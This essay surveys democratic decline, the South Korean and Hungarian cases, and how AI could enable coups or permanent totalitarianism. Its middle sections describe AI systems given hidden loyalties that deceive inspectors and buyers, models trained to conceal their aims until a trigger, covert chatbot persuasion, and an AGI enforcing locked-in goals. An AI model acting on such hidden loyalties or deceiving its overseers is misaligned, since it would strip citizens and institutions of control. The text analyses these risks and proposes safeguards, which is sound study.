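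Factionalism is one of the categories Vreeland objected to. Measuring it two years before a crisis reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because lesser violence often precedes a civil war. The model may succeed partly because it detects conflicts that have already started.

### Whether to liberalise or tighten control

Whether these findings give an autocrat a reason never to liberalize depends on how long the country would remain a mixed regime. Suppose the yearly risk of civil war is 1% in a full autocracy, 3% in a mixed regime and 0.5% in a full democracy.

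| Path | Risk of civil war over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stay autocratic | 39% | 63% |
| Liberalise and reach full democracy in 10 years | 40% | 53% |
| Liberalise and get stuck in the middle | 78% | 95% |

With these invented figures, a completed transition makes up for its added danger after about 50 years and is safer overall from then on, while a stalled one is much worse than not starting. If Vreeland is right that mixed regimes are no more dangerous than others, liberalising does little harm to peace even when it stalls. The table is also based on an autocracy staying as it is for a century, which few regimes in the data of Geddes and colleagues came close to doing.

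*Competitive authoritarian* regimes, which hold real elections but give incumbents a large unfair advantage, often complete the transition to democracy. Christopher Carothers found in 2018 that more than half of the 35 regimes originally classified this way had become electoral democracies, while fewer than a fifth had hardened into one-party rule under a single leader.

The 70% success rate that Nord and colleagues report for autocracies that start to democratise is too optimistic, because it leaves out countries whose progress reversed and which have moved to a different list. The rate covers only the ten autocracies now on their list of democratising countries, seven of which have become democracies. Of the 20 countries that democratised and are now becoming more autocratic again, 14 were democracies at some point, and only four still are.

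For a government already between autocracy and democracy, tightening control is another regime change, with its own risks. If it succeeds, the country becomes quiet but has an unchecked ruler. Judging by Goldstone's model, a better first step is to make losing an election less frightening, so that each side can accept defeat.

### Avoiding backsliding and surviving it

Democracies can avoid backsliding altogether, or they can stop it before free elections disappear. Researchers at V-Dem call these *onset resilience* and *breakdown resilience*, and use *bounce-back resilience* for countries that lose democracy and soon restore it.

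Wealth is the best-known protection. Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, studied 235 periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019. They estimated how likely a typical early twenty-first-century democracy was to survive for 20 years at different levels of income per head, excluding income from oil and similar resources. The last column extends these estimates to a century, assuming each risk stays constant.

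| Income per head | Chance of surviving 20 years | Implied chance of surviving 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 60% | 8% |
| $10,000 | 75% | 24% |
| $20,000 | 97% | 86% |

By this estimate, rich democracies are far more durable than any type of autocracy except perhaps monarchy, but poor democracies are not. The median country that lost its democracy would have needed more than 50 years of normal growth to become rich enough to be relatively safe. Turkey is the main exception. When Recep Tayyip Erdoğan took control, it was 70% richer than any democracy that had previously fallen.

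After 2000, the yearly risk of a military coup fell by 0.9 percentage points, while the risk of a takeover by an elected leader rose by 0.6 points. Milan Svolik found in 2015 that coups become much less likely after about two decades of democracy, but takeovers by elected leaders do not. However, Levitsky and Way argue in *Democracy's Surprising Resilience* (2023) that the vast majority of countries that became democratic between 1975 and 2000 have remained so even after the favourable conditions of that time ended. They say this is because these countries grew richer and more urban and because would-be autocrats find it hard to consolidate power.

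Researchers disagree about how often backsliding ends a democracy. Brownlee and Miao found that only eight of the 30 cases of substantial backsliding between 2000 and 2019 ended in breakdown. A study by V-Dem researchers that went back to 1900 found that more than two-thirds of cases did. Nord and colleagues put the share at 54%, because 15 of the 28 democracies on their current list of declining countries have already become autocracies.

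The numbers measure slightly different things. The list used by Nord and colleagues leaves out democracies that have already recovered, such as Poland, so 54% isn't the chance that a declining democracy will die. Brownlee and Miao count 20 breakdowns with no substantial backsliding beforehand, but more than half of these were takeovers by elected leaders, which are supposed to be gradual, so their measure may have missed the early stages. Together, the numbers suggest that backsliding is dangerous for poor and middle-income democracies and that rich ones have usually survived it.

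### Whether recoveries last

Nord and colleagues report that countries reversed about 70% of recent episodes of autocratisation, most often near the end of the leader's first electoral cycle. They attribute these reversals to a united opposition, active courts and legislatures, and sustained non-violent protest.

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) found in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* that more than half of the 68 turnarounds between 1900 and 2022 started and ended in regimes that were not democratic, so they restored only a milder autocracy. Among the countries that returned to democracy, most recoveries before 1994 lasted at least five years. Since then, only those in Mali and Malawi have lasted that long, and both countries stopped being democratic in the sixth year.

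Bianchi and colleagues give three reasons. First, allies of the old government who are still in office block reform, as Poland's constitutional court and president did after the 2023 election. Second, new leaders find the powers they inherit convenient. Zambia's Hakainde Hichilema, whom the previous government had jailed, won the presidency in 2021 on a promise of lawful rule and has since restricted the opposition. Third, conditions abroad are less favourable than they were in the 1990s.

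This test is strict, because a country fails it by slipping below the level it had regained, even if its elections remain free. Most declines end, but most recoveries don't last by this test, so many countries now move back and forth. The risk of catastrophe depends as much on how many years a country spends with weak checks as on the class it ends up in.

### How far democracy has declined

How far liberal democracy has declined worldwide depends on how countries are weighted. Nord and colleagues use an index of liberal democracy that runs from 0 to 1 and relies heavily on the judgement of country experts. If every country counts equally, the world average is back to its 1995 level, 10% below its 2012 peak. If countries are weighted by population, it is back to its 1978 level, 30% below its 2003 peak. If they are weighted by size of economy, it has fallen 36% since 2000.

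In a commentary printed in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators stand by the data but object that the report overstates the decline. They argue that a few huge countries, such as India and the United States, drive the weighted averages, and that the lines between classes of regime are arbitrary. They prefer to count countries equally.

Counting every country equally makes sense for judging how robust democracy is as a system. The weighted figures are more relevant to the risk of catastrophe, because a leader who escapes the checks on his power can do far more harm in India or the United States than in a small country.

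Another criticism is that gloomy news may have made the experts harsher. Andrew Little and Anne Meng suggested this in 2024, after they examined more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline. Such signs do not always show subtler damage, since a leader can harass newspapers for years before he needs to worry about an election.

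By V-Dem's measure, 44 countries were becoming more autocratic at the end of 2025 and 18 were becoming more democratic. The most striking decline was in the United States, whose score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. In one year it dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. Viktor Orbán took more than four years to lower Hungary's score by as much, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan took about a decade in Turkey. Nord and colleagues still class the United States as an electoral democracy.

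The legislature's ability to restrain the president fell more than any other part of the score, from 0.86 to 0.61 between 2024 and 2025. President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress, which his party controlled, passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters. The score for the courts fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84. Judges ruled, for instance, against orders targeting law firms that had represented Trump's opponents. This is the pattern to expect when one party holds both elected branches and judges have long terms.

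V-Dem's experts rate elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still reflects the 2024 election, which the report calls free and fair. The next edition will be the first to include the November 2026 midterm elections.

### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's response to martial law shows what stopping a leader requires. President Yoon Suk Yeol announced martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put the media under army control. Legislators could vote martial law down only if enough of them reached the chamber before soldiers cleared it.

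Stopping Yoon's martial law required many people to withhold support or delay the soldiers. The leader of Yoon's party, Han Dong-hoon, condemned the declaration almost at once, and 18 of the party's legislators joined the vote against it. Police had closed the gates of the National Assembly, so the 67-year-old speaker climbed over a fence. Staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers, while thousands of citizens blocked vehicles outside.

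Officers resisted more quietly. According to later testimony, Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who helped control the airspace over Seoul, held up clearance for the special forces' helicopters three times, delaying them by about 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun received an order to drag legislators out but told the reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading to the assembly. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, said Yoon had told him to help round people up and that he hadn't done so.

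Others, including the defence minister and several senior commanders, carried out the plan, and troops entered the election commission. Some cabinet ministers had objected beforehand but did not stop Yoon. The assembly voted against martial law at about 1 a.m., and he lifted it before dawn.

Removing Yoon took much longer. The first impeachment vote failed because most of his party boycotted it, but a week later enough of its members changed sides for a second vote to pass. In January 2025 his security guards turned away investigators who had come to arrest him, and the investigators succeeded only on their second attempt. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him in April, noting that citizens' resistance and soldiers' half-hearted obedience had made the assembly's quick vote possible. Voters elected the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, in June, and in February 2026 a court sentenced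 Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. Nord and colleagues now class South Korea as a liberal democracy again.

Yoon had several weaknesses that a more careful leader might avoid. The opposition controlled the assembly, he was unpopular, and he had told few people about his plan. Stopping him also required officers who could delay carrying out orders, which AI systems in their place might not do. But no single refusal decided the outcome, so a leader attempting the same thing would have to anticipate all of them.

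### Hungary, April 2026

The takeover in Hungary was slower. Orbán had governed since 2010, and Nord and colleagues rated the country's democratic decline the largest of those still under way at the end of 2025. They had classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018. In April 2026 the Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, a former insider of Orbán's party, won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament, and Orbán conceded that night.

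Voters in an autocracy aren't supposed to be able to remove their rulers, so this result needs explaining. One possibility is that V-Dem was too strict. Brownlee and Miao noted in 2022 that only one major research team called Hungary an autocracy, and they expected Orbán's career to end in an ordinary way. The other possibility is that a ruler can lose even an unfair election if enough people turn against him, as Yahya Jammeh did in the Gambia in 2016. Orbán's electoral rules, which give extra seats to the largest party, helped Tisza once it was ahead.

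Magyar has an advantage that Poland's government lacked. His two-thirds majority can amend the constitution without help from other parties, so he can lawfully undo much of what Orbán built and replace Orbán's appointees. But Orbán used a majority of the same size to write that constitution in 2011, and Hungary again has one party that the rest of parliament cannot block. By the five-year test of Bianchi and colleagues, the recovery cannot count as lasting until 2031 at the earliest.

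## Whether AI could let a few people seize a pluralist state

South Korean officers helped defeat martial law in 2024 by carrying out orders slowly. Every ruler needs soldiers to turn out, officials to process arrests and payments, and most of the population to keep working. In an *AI-enabled coup*, AI systems would replace the human supporters otherwise needed to seize power.

### Why taking power needs so many people

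A coup can succeed without the support of most of the army. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so they back whoever they expect to win. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explains Singh's argument in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the podcast AXRP. Plotters seize a radio station, announce that the generals support them and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody contradicts them, other units go along with the coup. A tenth of an army can defeat a majority that preferred the old government, because no unit knows that the others would resist too.

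The same logic protects established democracies. Their soldiers expect other soldiers to obey the constitution, so few will join a coup. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but few of them were in mature democracies.

A plotter who takes the capital still has to run the country. Davidson gives the example of a military regime in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government because of widespread discontent. An elected leader who dismantles checks one by one, as happened in Venezuela, needs judges, officials and party members to go along with him, and has to offer them a cause they can support.

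This need for cooperation is an unreliable check. China's government, for example, found more than a million officials to visit families in Xinjiang and report on them. But the need for cooperation has stopped some leaders, and it can work even when courts and legislatures have failed.

### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways advanced AI could remove this check and others. It assumes AI systems far more capable than those that existed when it came out in April 2025. These systems would surpass the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and could control robots that do the work of soldiers.

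The simplest route to seizing power is for an officeholder to insist that AI systems obey him. A president could argue that the armed forces answer to their commander-in-chief, so their machines should too. During a crisis, an army might buy robots trained to follow both the law and the president, with no clear rule about which comes first. Davidson thinks this would violate the spirit of the American constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it. A president with such an army would no longer have to worry that soldiers might refuse an illegal order.

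Loyal AI in the civil service would replace officials who might resign, stall or talk to a journalist. It would also let a leader use his existing powers fully. A tax office with enough staff to audit one return in a hundred can harass only a few of the government's opponents. With AI auditors, it could audit every opposition donor without breaking any law.

The second route is a hidden loyalty. An AI system would appear to serve the army or ministry that bought it while secretly serving someone else, most likely the head of the company that made it. He might first replace his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then have them build the loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. This would defeat the inspections that armies and ministries carry out before they buy equipment, and legislators could miss it even if they oversaw the army closely.

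Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until a particular moment, but in 2025 such deception was crude and easy to discover. A company that trained such a model would also run a lasting risk of exposure because, as Davidson points out, someone might invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy.

The third route is exclusive access to the strongest AI systems. A president today has good lawyers and strategists, but so do opposition parties, newspapers and the people who sue him. If only he and a few officials could use AI far better than anyone else's, his opponents would no longer have comparable help. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and that head start could become an enormous lead if AI began to speed up its own development.

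Davidson thinks a head of state could seize power with openly loyal machines alone, because a leader whom the army obeys doesn't need a brilliant strategy. Exclusive access to advanced AI would mainly help him get those machines installed. A company's leaders would have that access from the start, but they would have to keep the machines' loyalty to them secret, which is much harder. Sitting political leaders are therefore the more immediate worry, and they already account for a growing share of democratic breakdowns.

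Autocracies face this danger too. Davidson considers it very large in China and Russia, where the leader starts from a much stronger position. A party committee can remove its leader only if soldiers and police will act on its decision. If machines that obeyed only the leader replaced them, a party regime would become a personalist one. Such machines would therefore threaten the internal checks that seem to make some autocracies less dangerous than others.

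### Wealth and public understanding

Hadshar argues that power could also become extremely concentrated without a coup. One reason is economic. Olson's encompassing interest gives a government a selfish reason to keep people healthy and educated, but only while their work is valuable. If a ruler collects a third of national income and spends $1,000 on schooling that adds $6,000 to a worker's output, he gets $2,000 back. If machines do most of the work and the same schooling adds only $1,500, he gets $500 back and loses money. People who no longer work also can't pressure him by going on strike.

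*AI-Enabled Coups* compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that live off oil or minerals become less answerable to their citizens. Norway avoided the curse and stayed a democracy, but its institutions were already strong when it found oil.

A country or company with a monopoly on the best AI might also outgrow everyone else. No country now earns more than about a quarter of world income. A country that started with a quarter and tripled its economy while the others didn't grow would earn half. To earn 99%, it would have to grow almost 300-fold, so its rivals would have a long time to react unless growth became extraordinarily fast.

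Hadshar also worries that people may not understand what is happening in time to stop it. Companies and governments could keep their most capable systems secret. Events might move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow, and people might rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes a future in which Americans still hold elections and vote for whoever promises them the most, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. Voters would still have the legal right to remove their rulers, but they would no longer know enough to use it well.

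Hadshar calls the economic routes quite speculative and says interference with public understanding is the least studied part of her account. Researchers are now studying one part of that interference, persuasion, in large experiments.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid nearly 7,000 people to chat by text with a persuader, without telling them whether it was a human or an AI. In three of the four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how far each kind of persuader shifted their ratings, compared with a non-political chat.

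| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, who chose the topics and could win cash prizes. In a fourth study, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21p, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7p.

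The AI was more persuasive than the debaters mostly because it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly couldn't tell which were true. The effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people questioned again five to ten months later.

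Participants in these studies had agreed to a long conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who were using it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

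The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. That is equivalent to shifting a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The smaller figure is very uncertain, with a range from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the argument, although the researchers had added features to steer people towards economics. Those who did see it moved only about a fifth as far as people who had the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

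A one-point shift could still decide a close election. If half of all voters used the same chatbot and it switched one in a hundred of their votes from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by one point. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on subjects where people have already made up their minds, as in most big elections. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive.

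Other research also finds a gap between AI's ability to persuade and its actual influence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models outperform standard campaign advertisements. But advertisements reach people who didn't ask for them, and chatbots have trouble doing that. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is still no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology.

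These results make it less likely that a chatbot company could secretly persuade a country to accept a dictator. They are much weaker evidence about coups, because nobody has tested whether AI can persuade a general to break his oath or a legislator to change sides. A leader with machines that obeyed orders would also have less need to persuade anyone.

Control over what AI will argue for may matter more than how well it argues. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had the same AI, its suppliers could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions it will defend. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could strengthen people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as weaken it. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at spreading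 the theories, but whoever writes its instructions could leave that one out.

### Rival developers, cautious armies and citizens with AI

Several companies now compete to build the best AI, so a plotter at one of them would face rivals with their own systems. But Forethought argues that the number of companies may shrink as costs rise, or if one automates its research first and pulls ahead. A government might also merge them. Even if competition lasts, it gives little protection against a head of state, who can order loyal machines from any company willing to supply them.

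Armies and ministries are usually slow to adopt new technology and may be especially careful with weapons that choose their own targets. Forethought expects competition between countries to reduce this caution, particularly if war seems close. A plotter also wouldn't have to wait for a fully automated army. Davidson suggests that automating a tenth of the forces could be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

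Slow adoption is still valuable because it gives legislatures time to set rules. Real armies are also more complicated than the scenarios suggest. Davidson expects hundreds of different AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment, with contractors and security staff checking the designs. He thinks a company might be unable to keep secret control of all these systems.

Citizens, journalists and courts will have AI too, and could use it to read every government contract, spot unlawful orders or organise protests. Hadshar accepts that AI might make government more transparent. Davidson replies that good advice from AI doesn't give these groups control. An opposition party can't install its AI on the army's robots, and a flawless ruling written by a court's AI may still go unenforced. This reply is strong once the army has the robots, but much weaker before then, when better-informed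 citizens could stop a government from buying them.

A would-be dictator might also be afraid of his own AI, since a system that can deceive inspectors for him might be deceiving him too. Davidson agrees that this could make a company hesitate, because a coup would mean deploying its AI across the army faster than it otherwise would. But he doubts it would deter leaders who already trust their systems enough to sell them widely. If that trust were misplaced, their coup could leave the AI in charge.

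### Safeguards and who has adopted them

Forethought's proposals would build into machines, and the companies that make them, some of the resistance that people now provide:

- **Law before leaders.** AI systems should refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them, and refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty.
- **Divided command.** No one person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Large operations could need approval from several officials, with a possible veto for a court.
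- **Independent audits.** Outside experts should look for hidden loyalties, with access to a model's inner workings and training data.
- **Shared access.** Legislators from all major parties, auditors and courts should be able to use systems as good as the executive's, or at least oversee the most dangerous ones.
- **Several suppliers.** Armies should buy from companies that rely on different underlying AI systems.

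Requiring AI systems to follow the law works badly if a leader controls the people who make and interpret it. In El Salvador, the new constitutional judges ruled that President Bukele could run again, so an AI that followed the law would not have blocked him. Forethought also admits that it is unclear what an AI should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. One of its more speculative ideas, a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, avoids part of this problem.

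Having several suppliers can even raise the risk of a coup. Suppose each company independently has a 5% chance of selling the army systems with a hidden loyalty. With one supplier, the risk of a coup is 5%. With three, the chance that at least two are compromised is only 0.7%, but the chance that at least one is compromised is 14%. Three suppliers are therefore much safer if a plotter needs most of the army, but more dangerous if he needs only a third of it because the other machines don't intervene. The uncompromised systems would need orders to defend the constitution, and giving machines such orders is risky.

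By late 2026 parts of this programme existed, mostly by choice of the companies and agencies involved. OpenAI's published rules forbid uses of its models that erode participation in civic life. The American defence department contracted four AI companies as suppliers in 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model unusually good at finding security flaws and gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, early access so they could repair their systems. This spread a dangerous capability beyond one company, but Anthropic alone chose who received it.

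Contracts have proved a weaker safeguard than Forethought hoped when it argued that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. In February 2026 the defence department demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. A government that can turn to other suppliers doesn't have to accept one company's terms.

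A leader strong enough to seize power could also remove many other safeguards. Forethought answers that people who stand to lose from this would see him do it, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy chance came up. Safeguards already in place could prevent that chance from arising.

### The danger of a single project

Some people want to bring advanced AI development into one government-run project, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. They argue, much as Bostrom does for global governance, that a single developer would have no rival to race against and so could take more time over safety. They also argue that it could guard its systems better against spies and keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists.

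But such a project would also bring together most of what a plotter needs. Its leaders would have exclusive access to the best AI. Outsiders would struggle to find a hidden loyalty, because nobody else would understand the technology as well and the project's own AI might help conduct the audit. The army and the ministries would all depend on one supplier, so a single flaw or disloyal official could affect them all.

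Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on two risks that nobody can estimate well. Suppose competing developers have a 10% chance of causing a disastrous accident and a 2% chance of enabling someone to seize power. If both outcomes are equally bad, a single project that cut the accident risk to 5% would be safer overall only if the risk of a power seizure stayed below 7%. Hadshar thinks it is unclear whether concentrating power would reduce or increase the other dangers of AI, since a race to control the only project could be reckless.

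Some measures reduce more than one risk. An audit for hidden loyalties can also uncover an AI that has developed dangerous aims of its own, and good security protects against foreign spies as well as disloyal executives. Closer government supervision, by contrast, makes a coup by a company less likely but gives officials more control over the systems they would need to stage one themselves. Forethought therefore recommends avoiding a single project unless other risks require one. If a government does create one, Forethought recommends that legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries oversee it, and that several companies sell access to what it builds.

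## Whether technology could make a regime permanent

Anyone who seized a state with the help of AI would still have to keep control of it. No regime has lasted for ever, so people living under the worst ones could at least hope for something better for their grandchildren. People would not have that hope under *stable totalitarianism*, a totalitarian regime that lasts thousands of years or never ends.

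Becoming permanent is much harder than lasting a long time. Monarchies fell at about 2% a year in the data of Geddes and colleagues. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime would need a yearly risk of about 0.07%, nearly thirty times lower. Removing only some of the dangers would not be enough. Suppose a regime's 2% yearly risk consists of 1% from foreign enemies, 0.5% from revolt and 0.5% from bad successions. If technology eliminated the first two, the regime would still have an even chance of falling within about 140 years.

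### Why totalitarian regimes were short-lived

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be brief and concluded that they could have lasted much longer. Nazi Germany fell after less than 13 years, but only because it lost a war. Hitler had no serious opponents at home, and his generals wanted a more cautious foreign policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their hold on power was very secure even while millions of their subjects starved.

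Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan therefore argues that these systems ended because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to keep them, not because they didn't work. Khrushchev freed most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect gave farming back to private families, and Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms. The Soviet and Chinese parties survived their rulers' deaths, as most autocracies do, but both regimes became much less murderous.

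Caplan thinks these leaders changed course mainly because their countries had freer and richer neighbours. Future leaders came from among senior officials, who were the most likely to see foreign countries for themselves. A regime could cut itself off, as Albania and North Korea did, but it would then miss out on foreign ideas and fall behind, until its neighbours could overthrow it at little risk. In what Caplan calls the *totalitarian dilemma*, a regime needs loyal successors to last, but keeping up with its rivals exposes those successors to ideas that weaken their loyalty.

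The evidence for this is thin. Caplan accepts that the collapse of the Soviet bloc is effectively one observation, because the governments fell together. The Soviet economy had also almost stopped growing by the 1980s, so poor performance may have contributed more to reform than he allows. North Korea is another difficulty, because the Kim family has ruled since 1948 and Kim Jong Un kept the system going although he reportedly went to school in Switzerland. North Korea is far poorer than South Korea, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to attack. Falling behind may matter less to a regime that has such weapons.

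### Succession and world government

The dilemma would disappear if no freer country were left. A totalitarian world government could let its economy and science stagnate because nobody could overtake it, and its officials would never see a better way of life. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the world of the twentieth century, though one state might liberalise and make the others look bad.

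He worries most about technologies that would solve the succession problem. He doubts that better surveillance alone would make a regime last longer, since the Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to the regime came from sceptics inside the party. Brain scans might expose them, and genetic tests might keep independent-minded people out of the party. Drugs that stopped ageing might let a dictator avoid succession altogether. Together with world government, such technology would remove both the hidden sceptics and the example of other countries that produces them.

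Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 years. He calls this guesswork and gives it mainly to make his view clear enough to argue with. The estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25% if only one remains. Cheap genetic screening for personality has a smaller effect, lowering the estimate to 3% if parents are free to decide how to use it and raising it to 10% if governments regulate it extensively.

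Caplan's estimates are hard to reconcile with the rest of his chapter, which says a world government will probably emerge within a few centuries. If there were even a 50% chance of one, a 25% risk of lasting totalitarianism afterwards would make the total risk at least 12.5%. For the total to be 5%, as he estimates, the chance of a world government would have to be 20% or less.

Caplan also warns that fear of other catastrophes could lead people to create a world government, which would make permanent totalitarianism possible. This warning applies to Bostrom's proposals for global governance, though Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity would otherwise be doomed.

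### Clare's three conditions

AI has a much larger role in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), Stephen Clare's article for 80,000 Hours. Clare sets out three conditions: a totalitarian regime has to arise, dominate all or much of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely.

Clare expects the first condition to be met, since such regimes exist today. A regime could meet the second by conquest, or by taking over a great power or a future world government. Communist governments ruled about a third of the world's people in the mid-1980s, but they were rivals as well as allies. No regime has met the third condition so far, and Clare names three causes of this failure that AI might weaken.

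| Cause of past collapses | Example | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside competition | Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge | Better weapons and faster research could give one state a decisive lead, which it could keep by watching for rivals and attacking any that began to catch up |
| Internal resistance | Crowds and soldiers turned on Ceauşescu | Surveillance and lie detection could find organisers early, and autonomous weapons would not change sides |
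| Succession | The Soviet Union collapsed a few years after Gorbachev took over | An AI system could pursue a dictator's goals after his death |

Some dictators have tried to solve the succession problem by prolonging their own lives. Kim Il Sung, North Korea's founder, received blood transfusions from young people. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of dollars of state money on research on extending life, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

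### How AI could preserve a regime's goals

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work people can, would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals, and run institutions that pursued them, for millions of years.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how this might work:

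1. The founders write a constitution and train an AGI to understand it and to want to enforce it.
2. They give the AGI enough power to do so.
3. They store copies in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. As newer systems learn and change, the original AGI returns from storage to check that they still serve the same goals.

The essay compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle what the American constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court. Human institutions change partly because each generation of officials has its own views. With the original AGI always available, later officials would have no room to reinterpret the rules.

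Copying protects very well against random damage. Suppose each stored copy has a 1% chance of corruption every year. A single copy would have a 63% chance of becoming corrupt within a century. If the system instead kept nine independent copies, compared them every year, and corrected any that differed from the majority, the chance of most copies becoming corrupt in the same year at some point in the century would be about one in 800,000.

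But copying doesn't protect against a mistake in the original. If the founders trained the AGI badly, all nine copies would have the same flaw, and if one were corrected, the others would outvote it. Developers still can't reliably make AI systems do what they intend, so a dictator might lock in goals he never wanted, and his subjects could be just as trapped as if his plan had worked.

### One in 330 or one in 30,000

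Clare estimates the risk over roughly the next century by multiplying three probabilities. An earlier calculation gave about one in 30,000. 80,000 Hours has since updated the article in response to feedback, and the current figure is about a hundred times higher.

| Step | Earlier figure | Current figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The necessary technology appears | 10% | 25% | 2.5 times |
| Someone is in a position to use it this way, and tries | 3% | 25% | 8.3 times |
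| They succeed | 1% | 5% | 5 times |
| All three | 0.003% | 0.3% | about 100 times |

The largest increase is in the second step, whose definition also changed. In the earlier version, the step was that a totalitarian state would be the first to invent the technology, or that the first state to invent it would become totalitarian. In the current version, it is only that some leader or group will try to use the technology to entrench their rule. The new definition is better because a would-be dictator could start out in a democracy, and a regime could buy or steal the technology instead of inventing it.

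Caplan's estimate is 5% over 1,000 years, and Clare's is 0.3% over a century. Spread evenly, Caplan's comes to about 0.5% a century, which is close to Clare's. They reached these figures by quite different routes, so the agreement lends each some support, but only weakly, because neither based his numbers on data.

Althaus, who wrote with Baumann about malevolent leaders, thinks one in 30,000 is far too low for the outcome that worries him, in which a totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a substantial part of humanity's future indefinitely and causes enormous suffering there. He puts the chance of this at perhaps above 1%, though he agrees that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or most of the future. He guesses that autocracies, which often cooperate as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s, now account for 20% to 25% of the world economy. If they never reformed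 and nobody could conquer them, they might keep a similar share of the future.

Clare also describes a case in which one large country falls under permanent tyranny while others stay free. He suggests that taking over a great power may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. But the last step of his calculation requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which a regime content to keep its own territory wouldn't need. If dropping that requirement raised the chance of success at that step from 5% to 20%, his total would be 1.25%, slightly above Althaus's figure. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about which outcome to count.

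A smaller loss can matter more overall if it is much more likely. A 0.3% chance of losing the whole future is an expected loss of 0.3% of it, while a 2% chance of losing a fifth of the future is an expected loss of 0.4%.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Some of the technology in these scenarios already exists, and China has used it more than any other autocracy. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition helps local governments there prevent unrest. They matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts, including about 28,000 that police and other security agencies awarded to facial-recognition firms.

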